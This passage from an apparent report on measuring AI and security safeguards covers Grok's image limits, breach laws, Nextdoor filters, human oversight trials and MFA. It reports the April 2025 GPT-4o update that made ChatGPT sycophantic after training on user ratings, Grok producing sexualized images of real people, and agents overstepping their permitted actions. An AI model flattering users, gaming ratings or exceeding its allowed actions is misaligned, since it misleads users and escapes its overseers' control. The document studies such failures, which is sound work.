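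The second sample dates from the eve of X's announcement, so the technical measures can explain the fall only if X had already switched them on. The paywall alone might explain it. Paying users had made 22% of the images before the paywall and made virtually all of them afterwards. If 10% of paying users' images and 65% of everyone else's had always shown people in minimal attire, the paywall would have cut the combined share from 53% to 10%, even if Grok still granted every request. That would be a real reduction on X, but a company that copied only the filter would get none of it.

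The first sample also comes from the start of a craze. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Crazes fade on their own, and companies tend to act when attention peaks, so a before-and-after comparison makes almost any measure look effective.

The share can also make the improvement look too small, because it doesn't reflect how many images Grok produced. If the total fell by 80% while the share fell from 53% to 10%, the number of such images fell by 96%. Researchers would need to count requests as well as images to separate the effect of the safeguard from that of the craze. A drop in requests would suggest that users had lost interest or gone elsewhere, while a rise in the share of requests that Grok refused would suggest that the safeguard had worked. Researchers could also send Grok the same test requests every day. After the second step,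 Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined 50,041 public conversations in which Grok had made an image, dated February 19 to March 27, after the limits were introduced. In about 3%, a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had complied. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 53%, because AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, whatever the user had requested. Fontana and colleagues had no comparable figure from before the limits and say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell. They had asked X for data in late 2025, and X refused. A natural experiment needs a baseline, but outsiders often start collecting data only after the event has made the news.

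#### Where the images could go

The limits applied to Grok's account on X but not to its separate app or website. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 conversations from outside X on January 19, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it was far more explicit than anything the account on X had posted. Desmarais reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that users could avoid the new restrictions by going to the website. In the summer, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described a Wired investigation that still found such images among Grok's public creations.

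This shows that displacement was easy, but not how much occurred. Wired and AI Forensics had reported explicit images on the website on January 7, before either limit, so some of that activity was there already. Measuring displacement takes counts from both places:

Share displaced = increase elsewhere / decrease where the control applies

If sexualized images fell by 90,000 a week on X and rose by 30,000 on the app and website, a third of the drop would have moved there. That figure treats all images as equally harmful, but a private image may do less damage than one that X shows to the victim's followers, and a more explicit one may do more if it spreads. xAI could use its own records to calculate what share moved, but it has not published the counts.

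New laws may offer better comparisons. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that a European Union ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December 2026. Researchers could send identical requests from inside and outside the EU, and compare trends in victims' complaints. Minnesota has also passed a ban, but Masnick (2026) reports that xAI has sued to block it as unconstitutional. If a court suspends the law, researchers won't be able to study its effects.

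### Breach-notification laws

American states adopt many laws at different times, which gives researchers a series of comparisons. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, studied laws that require firms to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. In theory, a warned customer can freeze a credit report, and a firm that fears embarrassment will improve its security. California was the first state to adopt such a law, and 44 others had followed by the end of 2009.

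The researchers used identity theft reports that victims in every state made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009, grouped into half-year periods. They compared the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same period in other states, and adjusted for income, unemployment and related laws. This is a difference-in-differences design in which states adopted laws at different times. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1%.

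Romanosky and colleagues made two choices that would serve a study of AI safeguards well. They did not use the number of known breaches as the outcome, because the laws forced firms to reveal breaches they would once have hidden. They show that this number did rise, much as recorded incidents rise when a company installs a good monitoring tool. They also checked whether states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner, which would have confounded the comparison, and found no such pattern. The Californian law's co-author credited its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures".

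The true effect could well be larger than 6.1%. A firm's duty depends on where its customers live, so a national retailer that tightened its security because of California's law probably protected people in every state, including those without a law. That would shrink the measured difference between states. Notified victims may also be more likely to report identity theft, which would hide some of the reduction. Finally, because states adopted their laws at different times, the comparison group for later adopters includes states that already had a law. If the benefit is still growing in those earlier states, the estimate will be too low.

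Later research has not settled the matter. Kesari (abstract reproduced by Public Citizen) used synthetic controls and found that effects varied with the details of the law, which an average over all the laws would hide. Laws requiring only basic disclosure to consumers had small effects, laws that also required firms to notify regulators cut identity theft reports by about 10%, and overly broad laws were associated with a 4% increase.

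Studies of the breaches themselves contradict each other. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease, while *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found a significant one. Both used difference-in-differences on the same set of laws. Breach counts depend on disclosure, which the laws require, so the second finding is more surprising, but even a sound design leaves doubt about what the counts measure. More than a decade after the first estimate, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) called the laws' effectiveness "far from settled".

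### A staggered release on Change.org

Companies can create the same kind of comparison by releasing a feature in some countries before others. Change.org, a petition website, did this in 2023 with an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on October 2, eleven weeks before users in Australia did. The tool isn't a safeguard, but a study of safeguards could copy how the delay was used in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026).

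The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering outcome later. They confirmed that petitions in Australia and the other countries had followed parallel trends beforehand. Their comparison included everyone with access to the tool, whether or not they used it, because people who choose to use AI may write different petitions even without it. Writers with access appear to have used the tool for over half of their petitions.

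With access to the tool, the median petition grew from 110 words to 164, and its vocabulary became more varied. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to be better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. The tool may have had no effect on success or may have reduced it, but it is unlikely to have helped substantially.

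This is a clear example of a proxy outcome failing. Before the tool arrived, longer and better-written petitions tended to do well, so a company could reasonably have used writing quality to predict success. Once AI could improve the writing, the link weakened or reversed. Perhaps good writing had been a sign that the author was committed and would also promote the petition. An AI safeguard could fail the same way. If chatbots that mention a crisis line also tend to handle crises well, a rule that makes every chatbot mention one will raise that measure without improving the rest of the conversation.

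Corpus and colleagues also examined whether the tool attracted more writers. They didn't use difference-in-differences because the number of writers had not followed parallel trends in the different countries. Instead, they forecast participation from earlier trends and seasonal patterns, an approach closer to an interrupted time series. The actual number of writers was 354 below the forecast, well within the margin of error.

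Relying on one comparison country is a weakness because a local event, such as the national referendum Australia held twelve days after the launch, could distort the result. An analysis that added New Zealand and India gave consistent results. The researchers also had to leave out 26 weeks in which Change.org had tested the tool on some users, because they didn't know which users were in the test. Change.org has that information, so it could learn more from those weeks than outsiders could from the later delay.

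An AI company could release a new filter in three countries and hold it back in a fourth for eleven weeks. People in the fourth country would go without any protection it provides, which is easier to justify if nobody knows whether the filter works. But eleven weeks may be too short to study rare harms.

### Character.AI and the missing study of harm

Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, introduced one of the most drastic safeguards so far. It ended open-ended conversations for users under 18 on November 25, 2025, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). No published study appears to have measured whether this change reduced harm to teenagers, or whether state laws on companion chatbots have reduced harm.

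Existing research suggests what such a study should look for. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that users can easily register with a false age, and cites anecdotal evidence that young people still gain access. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users supported stronger protection for minors but thought abrupt, total restrictions harmed people who relied on the chatbots for support. Restrictions could therefore reduce or increase harm.

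Researchers could compare hospital visits for self-harm among 13- to 17-year-olds with visits among people aged 18 to 22, before and after the change. The older group would help account for general trends but not for the school calendar, so researchers should also compare the same months in earlier years. But most teenagers never used the app. If 10% did, and losing open-ended chat reduced their risk by 20%, the rate among all teenagers would fall by only 2%. A study would need nearly 80,000 visits in each age group in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, even if the numbers varied only by chance.

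A study of people who used the app before the change would be far more sensitive. With users' consent, researchers could link account records to health records and compare those who were 16 or 17 on November 25 with those who were 18 or 19. Four features would matter most:

- Minors who got back in with a false age should stay in the affected group. Leaving them out would compare only the most compliant teenagers with all the young adults.
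- The outcomes should include emergency care, and also signs of lost support, such as calls to crisis lines.
- Researchers should measure use of rival chatbots, because a teenager who moves to a less careful one may be worse off.
- Follow-up should end before many of the 17-year-olds turn 18 and regain access.

It is too late to survey these users about how they felt before the change, so the study would need existing records and Character.AI's cooperation. State laws could allow a comparison without a company's help, but only if companies limit their changes to the states that require them. If a company applies California's rules nationwide, it may protect more teenagers, but researchers would have no unaffected state for comparison.

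## Randomized deployments

A company can use a randomized deployment to learn what a safety control, such as a filter, does without waiting for a new law or a staggered release. A computer randomly assigns users or organizations to a group with the control or a group without it, so their own choices don't affect which group they are in.

Random assignment removes confounding by organizational maturity. Among the insurer's 1,000 invented customers, a control that did nothing seemed to prevent 57% of incidents, because mature firms were more likely to choose it. If a coin toss determines who gets the control instead, each group of 500 will have about 250 mature firms (2% yearly risk) and 250 immature ones (10%). Both groups can then expect 30 incidents, a rate of 6%, so the control no longer appears to prevent any. This works without measuring maturity, because chance spreads every characteristic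 across both groups, including those that no questionnaire covers.

The split won't be exact. In 95% of such draws, between 47% and 53% of the firms in each group will be mature, which could make the expected incident rates differ by up to half a percentage point. Confidence intervals account for this chance variation. Researchers also have to compare the groups as originally assigned. If 100 immature firms never install the control and the researchers drop them, the incident rate among the remaining 400 falls to 5%, and the useless control seems to prevent a sixth of incidents. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this error by keeping every firm in its original group.

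Random assignment doesn't show whether the chosen outcome measures harm, whether people in one group affect those in the other, what happened to those who dropped out, or whether the result would hold elsewhere.

### Two filters on Nextdoor

Nextdoor is a social network where neighbors join with their real names and addresses. It has run trials of two filters that hide offensive content without deleting it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analyzes 100,000 users from each trial, half with the filter and half without.

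The 2022 filter hid a comment only after a member had reported it as hurtful and Nextdoor's own model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. By then, many people had already read it. The later filter, which Nextdoor began testing in November 2023, used Google's Perspective tool to score the toxicity of posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared, and kept the most toxic ones out of the newsfeed.

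| Outcome | 2022 trial | 2023–24 trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views of offensive comments | 12% lower | 70% lower |
| Views of offensive posts | Not targeted | 95% lower |
| Visits to the site | No significant change | No significant change |
| Posts, comments and reactions that users made | No significant change | No significant change |
| Offensive posts and comments that users wrote | No significant change | No significant change |

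If the harm is reading insults, the later filter reduced it by removing most of them from the newsfeed. But Perspective both chose which posts to hide and defined which posts counted as offensive, so the 95% figure is mostly evidence that the filter was running. A cruel post that Perspective scored as harmless would be neither hidden nor counted. The absolute reduction was also small, because only about one in 1,700 posts the unfiltered group viewed was offensive.

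Neither trial detected a change in how much offensive content people wrote, which is the outcome that matters if the harm is neighbors attacking one another. One likely reason is that people never learned the filter had hidden their posts. Grüning and Katsaros cite a Facebook study in which removing a comment and notifying its author reduced later offenses, while silent filtering did not.

The trials were less sensitive to this outcome than their size suggests. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Users in the later trial wrote an average of only 0.002 offensive comments, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an effect of that size would be roughly half the average. If the filter cut offensive comments by a third, the trial might well have missed it.

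And if the harm is distress, or a feud that continues in the street, neither trial measured it.

Spillover, in which one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, could also hide a benefit. Nextdoor assigned the filter to individuals, so an author whose insult was hidden from half the neighbors could still get angry replies from the other half. If everyone had the filter, the insult might get no reaction and the author might lose interest. Nextdoor could test this by assigning the filter to whole neighborhoods, though it would need more users to get an equally precise answer.

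### When users leave

Spillover was less of a problem in a larger trial on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, where users rarely follow one another. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studied 8 million users. The platform replaced personalized recommendations with random posts for 2 million of them, chosen at random.

Over a month, those users viewed 27% fewer toxic posts, mainly posts attacking India's Muslim minority. They also viewed 14% fewer posts overall, so about half of the reduction in toxic views came from using the platform less. A survey of more than 8,000 users found that the most affected users had moved to other apps, where some of the harm may have continued.

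Users with a taste for toxic posts were also more likely to quit. Comparing only the people who stayed would then make the change look better than it was, because more of these users would be missing from one group. Kalra used a method called Lee bounds to check how much this could matter. The method removes enough users from the group that lost fewer to equalize the dropout rates, once by removing those with the highest outcome values and once by removing those with the lowest. The two results give a range for the effect. The range was narrow, so uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the results.

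### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tests most changes to ChatGPT on a small share of users before releasing them. These A/B tests compare two versions of a product, normally by randomly assigning each user to one of them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a harmful update partly because of its A/B test results.

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

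OpenAI's A/B tests had looked good. They measured whether users gave answers a thumbs-up, which answers they preferred side by side, and how they used the product. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model can do well on all three. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by ratings it had trained the model to get.

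Random assignment let OpenAI's A/B tests reliably show that users liked the new version, but OpenAI concluded that the tests "didn't have the right signals" to reveal the new version's sycophancy. A test with a hundred times as many users would have produced the same misleading result with a narrower confidence interval. OpenAI could have detected the problem by having reviewers grade a random sample of conversations from each version for sycophancy.

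Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed that the model was slightly off, but the company overruled them because the user data was positive. The testers' impressions were weaker evidence than the user data, but they were right because they addressed the relevant question.

### Does a human overseer correct the AI?

Many laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require people to oversee certain AI systems. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a researcher behind an experiment on grading says that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

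The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI-supported decisions with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were volunteers who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

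The experiment had three groups of similar size: one had no AI, one got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one got recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and generic AIs equally often. Without AI, they favored women. With the fair AI, they favored neither gender, and with the generic AI, they favored men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team that summarized the study, concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

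The results support that statement, but they don't show that oversight is useless. The experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it didn't measure how much discrimination the overseers removed. They may have removed a lot, because they chose the applicant the AI clearly preferred only about 55% of the time.

In an invented example with 100 pairs of a man and a woman, professionals choose the man 45 times on their own and 55 times with the generic AI, while the AI alone would choose him 80 times. Adding the overseen AI to a human process then gives men ten more places, while adding an overseer to an AI that already decides alone gives them 25 fewer. A government deciding whether to allow the AI needs the first comparison, and one deciding whether to require an overseer needs the second. Gaudeul and colleagues could estimate the AI's own choices from the grades it gave the applicants.

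A trial at a Chinese vending-machine company did include an AI without human correction. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 553 workers who restocked machines. Some had to accept the AI's decisions, some could change them freely, and some could reduce the stock of at most two products per machine. Compared with accepting the AI's decisions, free changes cut inventory by 1.95% but cut sales by 1.19%, while limited changes cut inventory by 1.28% without reducing sales. Human correction clearly can make a system's results worse, though lost sales aren't a safety harm. The rules for correcting the AI can matter as much as whether correction is allowed.

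Many trials of "human-in-the-loop" systems don't test whether human supervision reduces harm. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment for which Alibaba randomly selected 647 customer service workers. Some supervised an AI agent in the chats it could handle, while the others answered every chat themselves. This comparison measures the effect of introducing a supervised AI, not the effect of the supervision.

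#### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents often ask for permission before they act. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested such requests in a simulated working day with 18 actions. The 34 people in the human-in-the-loop group saw an average of seven actions that overstepped what the agent should do, and they approved 40% of them. That is a poor record for a safeguard, but the requests still stopped the other 60%, which an agent that didn't need permission would have carried out.

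Another group first wrote four rules about what the agent could do. When the agent asked these people about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time. That figure can't be fairly compared with the 40%, because they saw only the actions that their rules had referred to them. Random assignment makes whole groups comparable, but not parts of them that form later. A fairer comparison counts every overreaching action, and the group with rules also did worse on that measure. In an analysis of the first 94 participants, the share of overreach they blocked was 25 percentage points lower than in the human-in-the-loop group (95% confidence interval 10 to 40).

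These results may not hold outside the laboratory, where an agent's requests are usually wrong less often. According to research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, as errors become rarer, people spend more of their effort checking correct work, and keeping them vigilant costs more. An overseer who catches 60% of errors when seven in 18 actions are wrong might catch a far smaller share when one in 1,000 is.

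Overseers can also trust an AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people doing online fact-checking also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, yet made less effort when the AI was confident. Human oversight therefore has no single effect that one trial could measure.

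### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult in its medical records software that uses GPT-4o to review what clinicians enter. A green mark means no concerns, and yellow marks advice the clinician can ignore. Red marks a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes the decision.

Researchers have studied the tool twice, randomly assigning clinicians both times. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluates Penda's initial roll-out. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a formal trial.

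| | Roll-out, January to April 2025 | Trial, April to July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assignment | Half the clinicians within each of 15 clinics (57 with the tool and 49 without in the analysis) | 103 clinicians across 16 clinics (52 with the tool, 51 without) |
| Cases | Nearly 40,000 visits, with a random sample of 5,666 for doctors to rate | 9,347 patients in the main analysis |
| Main outcome | Errors that doctors found in the records | Treatment failure within 14 days, such as a missed diagnosis or symptoms that didn't clear up |
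| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Failure in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without, with no significant difference |
| Funding | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis | The Gates Foundation |

The reduction in errors is encouraging. The doctors who rated the records did not know which clinicians had the tool, but they saw only what the clinicians had written down. A tool that prompts fuller notes can make care look better without changing it. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

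In the first month of the roll-out, clinicians with the tool resolved only slightly more of the serious problems it found than clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then added coaching and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues, so the roll-out tested these measures as well as the software. A clinic that installed the tool without the coaching or rankings might get much less from it.

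In the later trial, clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes and treatment plans, but their patients did not do detectably better. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction probably changed because patients seen with and without the tool were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 90 patients saw a clinician who had the tool and 585 saw one who did not, while at another the numbers were 1,088 and 401. If failure was more common at some clinics, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics. Thousands of patients took part, but the trial randomized only 103 clinicians, which made this kind of imbalance more likely.

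Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to one caused. The range includes no effect, but the tool may still help. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller one. A smaller fall would still be worth having because running the model cost an average of four cents per patient.

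Losing track of a small share of patients can matter when the outcome is rare. The trial lost track of 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the comparison group. That is under 1% of all patients, but the two groups had only 196 treatment failures between them. The tool also had some spillover into the comparison group, because clinicians in both groups worked side by side and a software error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to it. Both sources of spillover would tend to make a useful tool look less effective.

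It is also unclear how far the result applies elsewhere. Penda already audits its clinicians regularly, so the tool may have had less to correct than in a clinic without such checks. AI models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4o.

### A field study without a comparison group

*Safety Nudges*, the study of warnings shown beside chatbot answers, compared the same 45 people in a week with hidden warnings and a week with visible ones. It was not randomized, so anything else that changed between the weeks, including the novelty of taking part, could have affected the results.

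The participants were also unusual. Of the 419 people who started the eligibility survey, 134 qualified and 45 finished the study, which paid up to $100 each. People who found the software annoying or hard to install were probably more likely to drop out, which would make the warnings look more popular than they are.

Forty-four of 45 participants said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but their behavior changed much less. They questioned or checked the chatbot's answer in 10.8% of cases after a visible warning and in 8.7% after a problem that the software had kept hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", which is a risk if the detector misses problems.

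*Safety Nudges* could have used its existing software to show a random half of the warnings and hide the rest, so that each person served as their own comparison in the same week. However, a warning might also make someone more careful with the next answer, which would shrink the measured effect. Giving the warnings to a random half of the participants would avoid this spillover but require many more people.

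### How many people a rare harm requires

A trial that measures serious harm directly needs enough cases to compare. Say that a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users during the trial (R₀), and a filter would reduce this to 1 in 200,000 (R₁). The usual formula gives the number of people each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [R₀(1 − R₀) + R₁(1 − R₁)] / (R₀ − R₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect, known as 80% power. With these risks:

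n ≈ 7.85 × 0.000015 / 0.000005² ≈ 4.7 million

The trial would need about 4.7 million people per group, or 9.4 million in all. Researchers would expect only 47 cases without the filter and 24 with it, and the result would depend almost entirely on those few cases. If the filter prevented a quarter of cases instead of half, each group would need about 22 million people.

Kalra's 8 million users show that a large platform can run a trial close to this size. Finding out who came to harm is harder, because a suicide or a hospital admission happens away from the platform, and linking millions of accounts to health records raises serious privacy problems. Even the AI Consult researchers, who telephoned their patients, recorded too few hospital admissions and deaths to study them properly (14 with the tool and 17 without). Simulations indicated that detecting a modest effect would take more than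 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

There are three main ways to make a trial smaller, each with a cost.

Researchers can count a precursor, a more common event that tends to come before the harm, such as a chatbot failing to respond to a suicidal message. If the precursor affects 1 in 1,000 users, detecting a 50% reduction takes about 47,000 people per group. But preventing the precursor may not prevent the harm. For example, AI Consult clearly improved clinicians' notes, but its effect on patients is still uncertain.

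**High-risk groups.** A trial among users with a 1 in 1,000 risk of the harm itself would also need about 47,000 people per group. It wouldn't show what the filter does for everyone else, who may account for much of the harm. If these high-risk users were 0.5% of all users and the overall risk was 1 in 100,000, half of all cases would occur among other users. The company would also have to identify vulnerable people to study them.

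Ten companies could run a pooled trial, each contributing 470,000 users per group. They would need a common definition of harm, and each should compare its own two groups before anyone combines the results, so that differences between companies don't distort the estimate. But the companies' filters would differ, so a pooled benefit could come from two excellent filters and eight useless ones, and the trial would have too few cases to tell which were which.

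### Withholding a safeguard

One objection to randomized trials is that they leave some people unprotected. If a company believes that a filter prevents suicides, it seems wrong to switch it off for half its users to test whether it does.

The strength of the objection depends on what the company knows. Withholding a safeguard is hard to defend when there is good reason to think it works, as with automatic emergency braking. But many AI safeguards, like new drugs, might help, do nothing or do harm. A filter that blocks conversations about self-harm could drive away someone who needed to talk. Turning the filter on for everyone is also an experiment, but it exposes twice as many people as an evenly split trial and has no comparison group for detecting harm.

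One way to reduce the risk of a trial is a staggered roll-out, which gives everyone the safeguard eventually and uses chance only to decide who gets it first. This is easiest to justify when a company can't reach everyone at once anyway. Penda's initial roll-out worked this way, and an ethics committee decided that patients did not need to give extra consent, partly because the study did not change the care they would otherwise have received. But the comparison ends once the last group gets the safeguard, so a staggered roll-out is poor at detecting harms that develop slowly.

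Researchers can also compare two versions of a safeguard, so that nobody goes without one. This can show which version is better but not whether either works, and it usually requires a much larger trial. If one filter prevents 50% of a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 people and another prevents 60%, detecting the difference would take about 71 million people per group.

Stopping rules specify in advance when a trial must end early because one group is clearly doing worse. In the AI Consult trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the study. The trial had no rule for stopping early if the tool proved effective. Checking the results five times with the usual 5% threshold raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%, so early checks need a stricter threshold. Stopping rules offer little protection against very rare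 harms, because there will be too few cases to justify stopping until late in the trial.

Trials that run a detector silently raise a harder problem, because they withhold warnings from people who may be in danger. In the first week of *Safety Nudges*, the software hid 75 detections that it had rated high-risk, a label reserved for immediate threats to someone's safety, security or wellbeing. Some were probably false alarms, and the participants had agreed to take part. But a company that detects a suicidal user and does nothing for the sake of a comparison is harder to defend than one that never looked. A trial could show the most serious warnings to everyone and randomize only the rest, but it would then not measure whether warnings reduce harm in the cases that matter most.

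Consent varies widely. Patients in the AI Consult trial consented in writing, while the Indian platform's users consented only by accepting its terms of service. Yale University's ethics board approved the Nextdoor studies in May 2023 and October 2024, months after Nextdoor had enrolled the users, so its review could not change how the company treated them.

### Trials that stay inside companies

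Technology companies routinely run randomized tests. OpenAI describes small A/B tests as a normal step before it updates a model. Few of the results become public, and Grüning and Katsaros note that most of those that do are in company blog posts and press interviews, with little detail about the experiments. When a whistleblower testified about Meta's treatment of teenagers, the company responded that it had introduced more than 30 safety tools. Without published tests, outsiders can't tell whether any of those tools helped.

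Selective publication can undo the benefits of randomization. If companies test 40 useless filters, on average one will show a statistically significant benefit by chance. If that is the only result they publish, the public will see a well-designed trial of a filter that seems to work.

Outside researchers can guard against this by registering a trial before it starts and securing the right to publish whatever it finds. Kalra did both, but had to agree to keep the platform's name secret. Nextdoor let Grüning and Katsaros decide whether to publish, and checked their manuscript only for factual errors about the platform and for confidential information. Both published studies reported results that were unflattering to the companies, a 35% drop in usage at one and a filter that left behavior unchanged at the other.

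## Two controls studied by several methods: multi-factor authentication and phishing training

Researchers seem to have studied two older security controls, multi-factor authentication and phishing training, more thoroughly than any AI safeguard. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login. Phishing training teaches employees to recognize emails that try to trick them into giving away a password or installing malicious software. Studies of these controls have used account records, insurance claims, surveys and randomized trials. Their results differ widely, largely because they counted different things.

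### Multifactor authentication, account by account

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often attackers took over business accounts on Microsoft's login service between April and September 2022. Specialists who reviewed accounts with suspicious activity confirmed 1,525 takeovers of accounts with multifactor authentication and 15,195 of accounts without it. Reviewers miss most takeovers, so the researchers used random samples of accounts to estimate what share the reviewers had found, then scaled up both counts. The estimated risk of takeover was 0.0079% with multifactor authentication and 1.0071% without it, a reduction of 99.2%.

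The scaling implies that reviewers found one in 39 takeovers of protected accounts but only one in 466 of the others. If they had found the same share in both groups, the reduction would be about 91%. The study also didn't adjust for who used multifactor authentication. Customers' administrators usually decide that, and careful administrators probably protect accounts in other ways. But confounding can't easily explain an effect this large. To produce even a 91% reduction, a single hidden factor would have to be more than ten times as common among the unprotected accounts and also multiply the risk more than tenfold.

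A second analysis by Meyer and colleagues has a clearer counterfactual, because the attackers already had the right password, which would normally have let them in. Multifactor authentication stopped them at 98.6% of 7,861 accounts. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's app about 1%.

Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied the extra checks that Google makes when a login looks suspicious, even if the user has never turned on multifactor authentication. Using records of known attacks from 2018, they calculated how often attackers failed each check. A prompt on the user's phone stopped 99% of attacks based on phishing and 90% of attacks aimed at a particular person. Codes sent by text message stopped 96% of phishing-based attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. Asking where the user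 had last logged in stopped only 10% of phishing-based attacks. The results for targeted attacks are less certain because they come from only 453 checks on 214 accounts.

The checks also made it harder for legitimate users to sign in. In an experiment with people on familiar devices or networks, only 35% passed a phone prompt and 45% passed a text-message check, though Google let them skip the check after five seconds. About 97% of legitimate users got into their accounts within a short time.

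### Why the insurance figure is so much lower

In Marsh McLennan's insurance data, organizations that required multifactor authentication in all three areas covered by the questionnaire had a 31% lower risk of a cyber event (a signal strength of 1.44). According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, that was the smallest reduction among the eleven controls tested.

An organization has many accounts, and an attacker may need only one. If takeovers are independent and happen at the rates Microsoft estimated, an organization with 15,000 accounts would almost certainly lose at least one in five months without multifactor authentication, and would still have a 69% chance of losing one with it. This 31% reduction matches the one in the insurance data only by coincidence. In the calculation, nearly every unprotected organization has an event, whereas only 9.6% of all the organizations in the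 insurance data had one. Most stolen accounts evidently never lead to a claim or a warning to an insurer.

More likely, many insured events don't involve a stolen password, since attackers also use other methods, such as exploiting software flaws. If 31% of events began with a stolen password and multifactor authentication stopped 99% of those, total events would fall by about 31%. The account figure and the insurance figure would then both be right, just as emergency braking can halve one kind of crash while reducing all claims by 8%. Marsh McLennan could check this by sorting events by how they began.

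Marsh McLennan blames patchy implementation. Of the three areas, only remote logins had a signal strength above 1 when taken separately (1.25). Gaps can remove much of the benefit. If a firm protects 900 of its 1,000 accounts, Microsoft's rates imply 89% fewer takeovers instead of 99%, and attackers who concentrate on the other 100 accounts could reduce the benefit much further. But partial protection should still be no worse than none, so gaps alone don't explain the two scores below 1. Company size may also be hiding some of the benefit.

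*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests that large organizations in the insurance data may face more skilled attackers. Google's results confirm that skill matters, but skill can't explain the whole gap. Even if every event were a targeted attack with a stolen password, and text-message codes stopped 76% of them, the signal strength would still be above 4. Repeated attempts could lower it, because Google counted each check separately. If an attacker could make four independent attempts, the codes would stop all four only 33% of the time (0.76⁴).

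Microsoft and Google were also studying their own products, so their exact figures are less trustworthy, although Google published poor results for some of its checks. Commercial interest probably doesn't explain the low insurance figure, because Marsh McLennan had already named multifactor authentication as one of its 12 key controls.

Multifactor authentication very probably stops most attacks that depend on a stolen password. Its effect on an organization's total losses is much less certain, and the true figure could be well above or below 31%.

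### Phishing training in surveys, claims and company records

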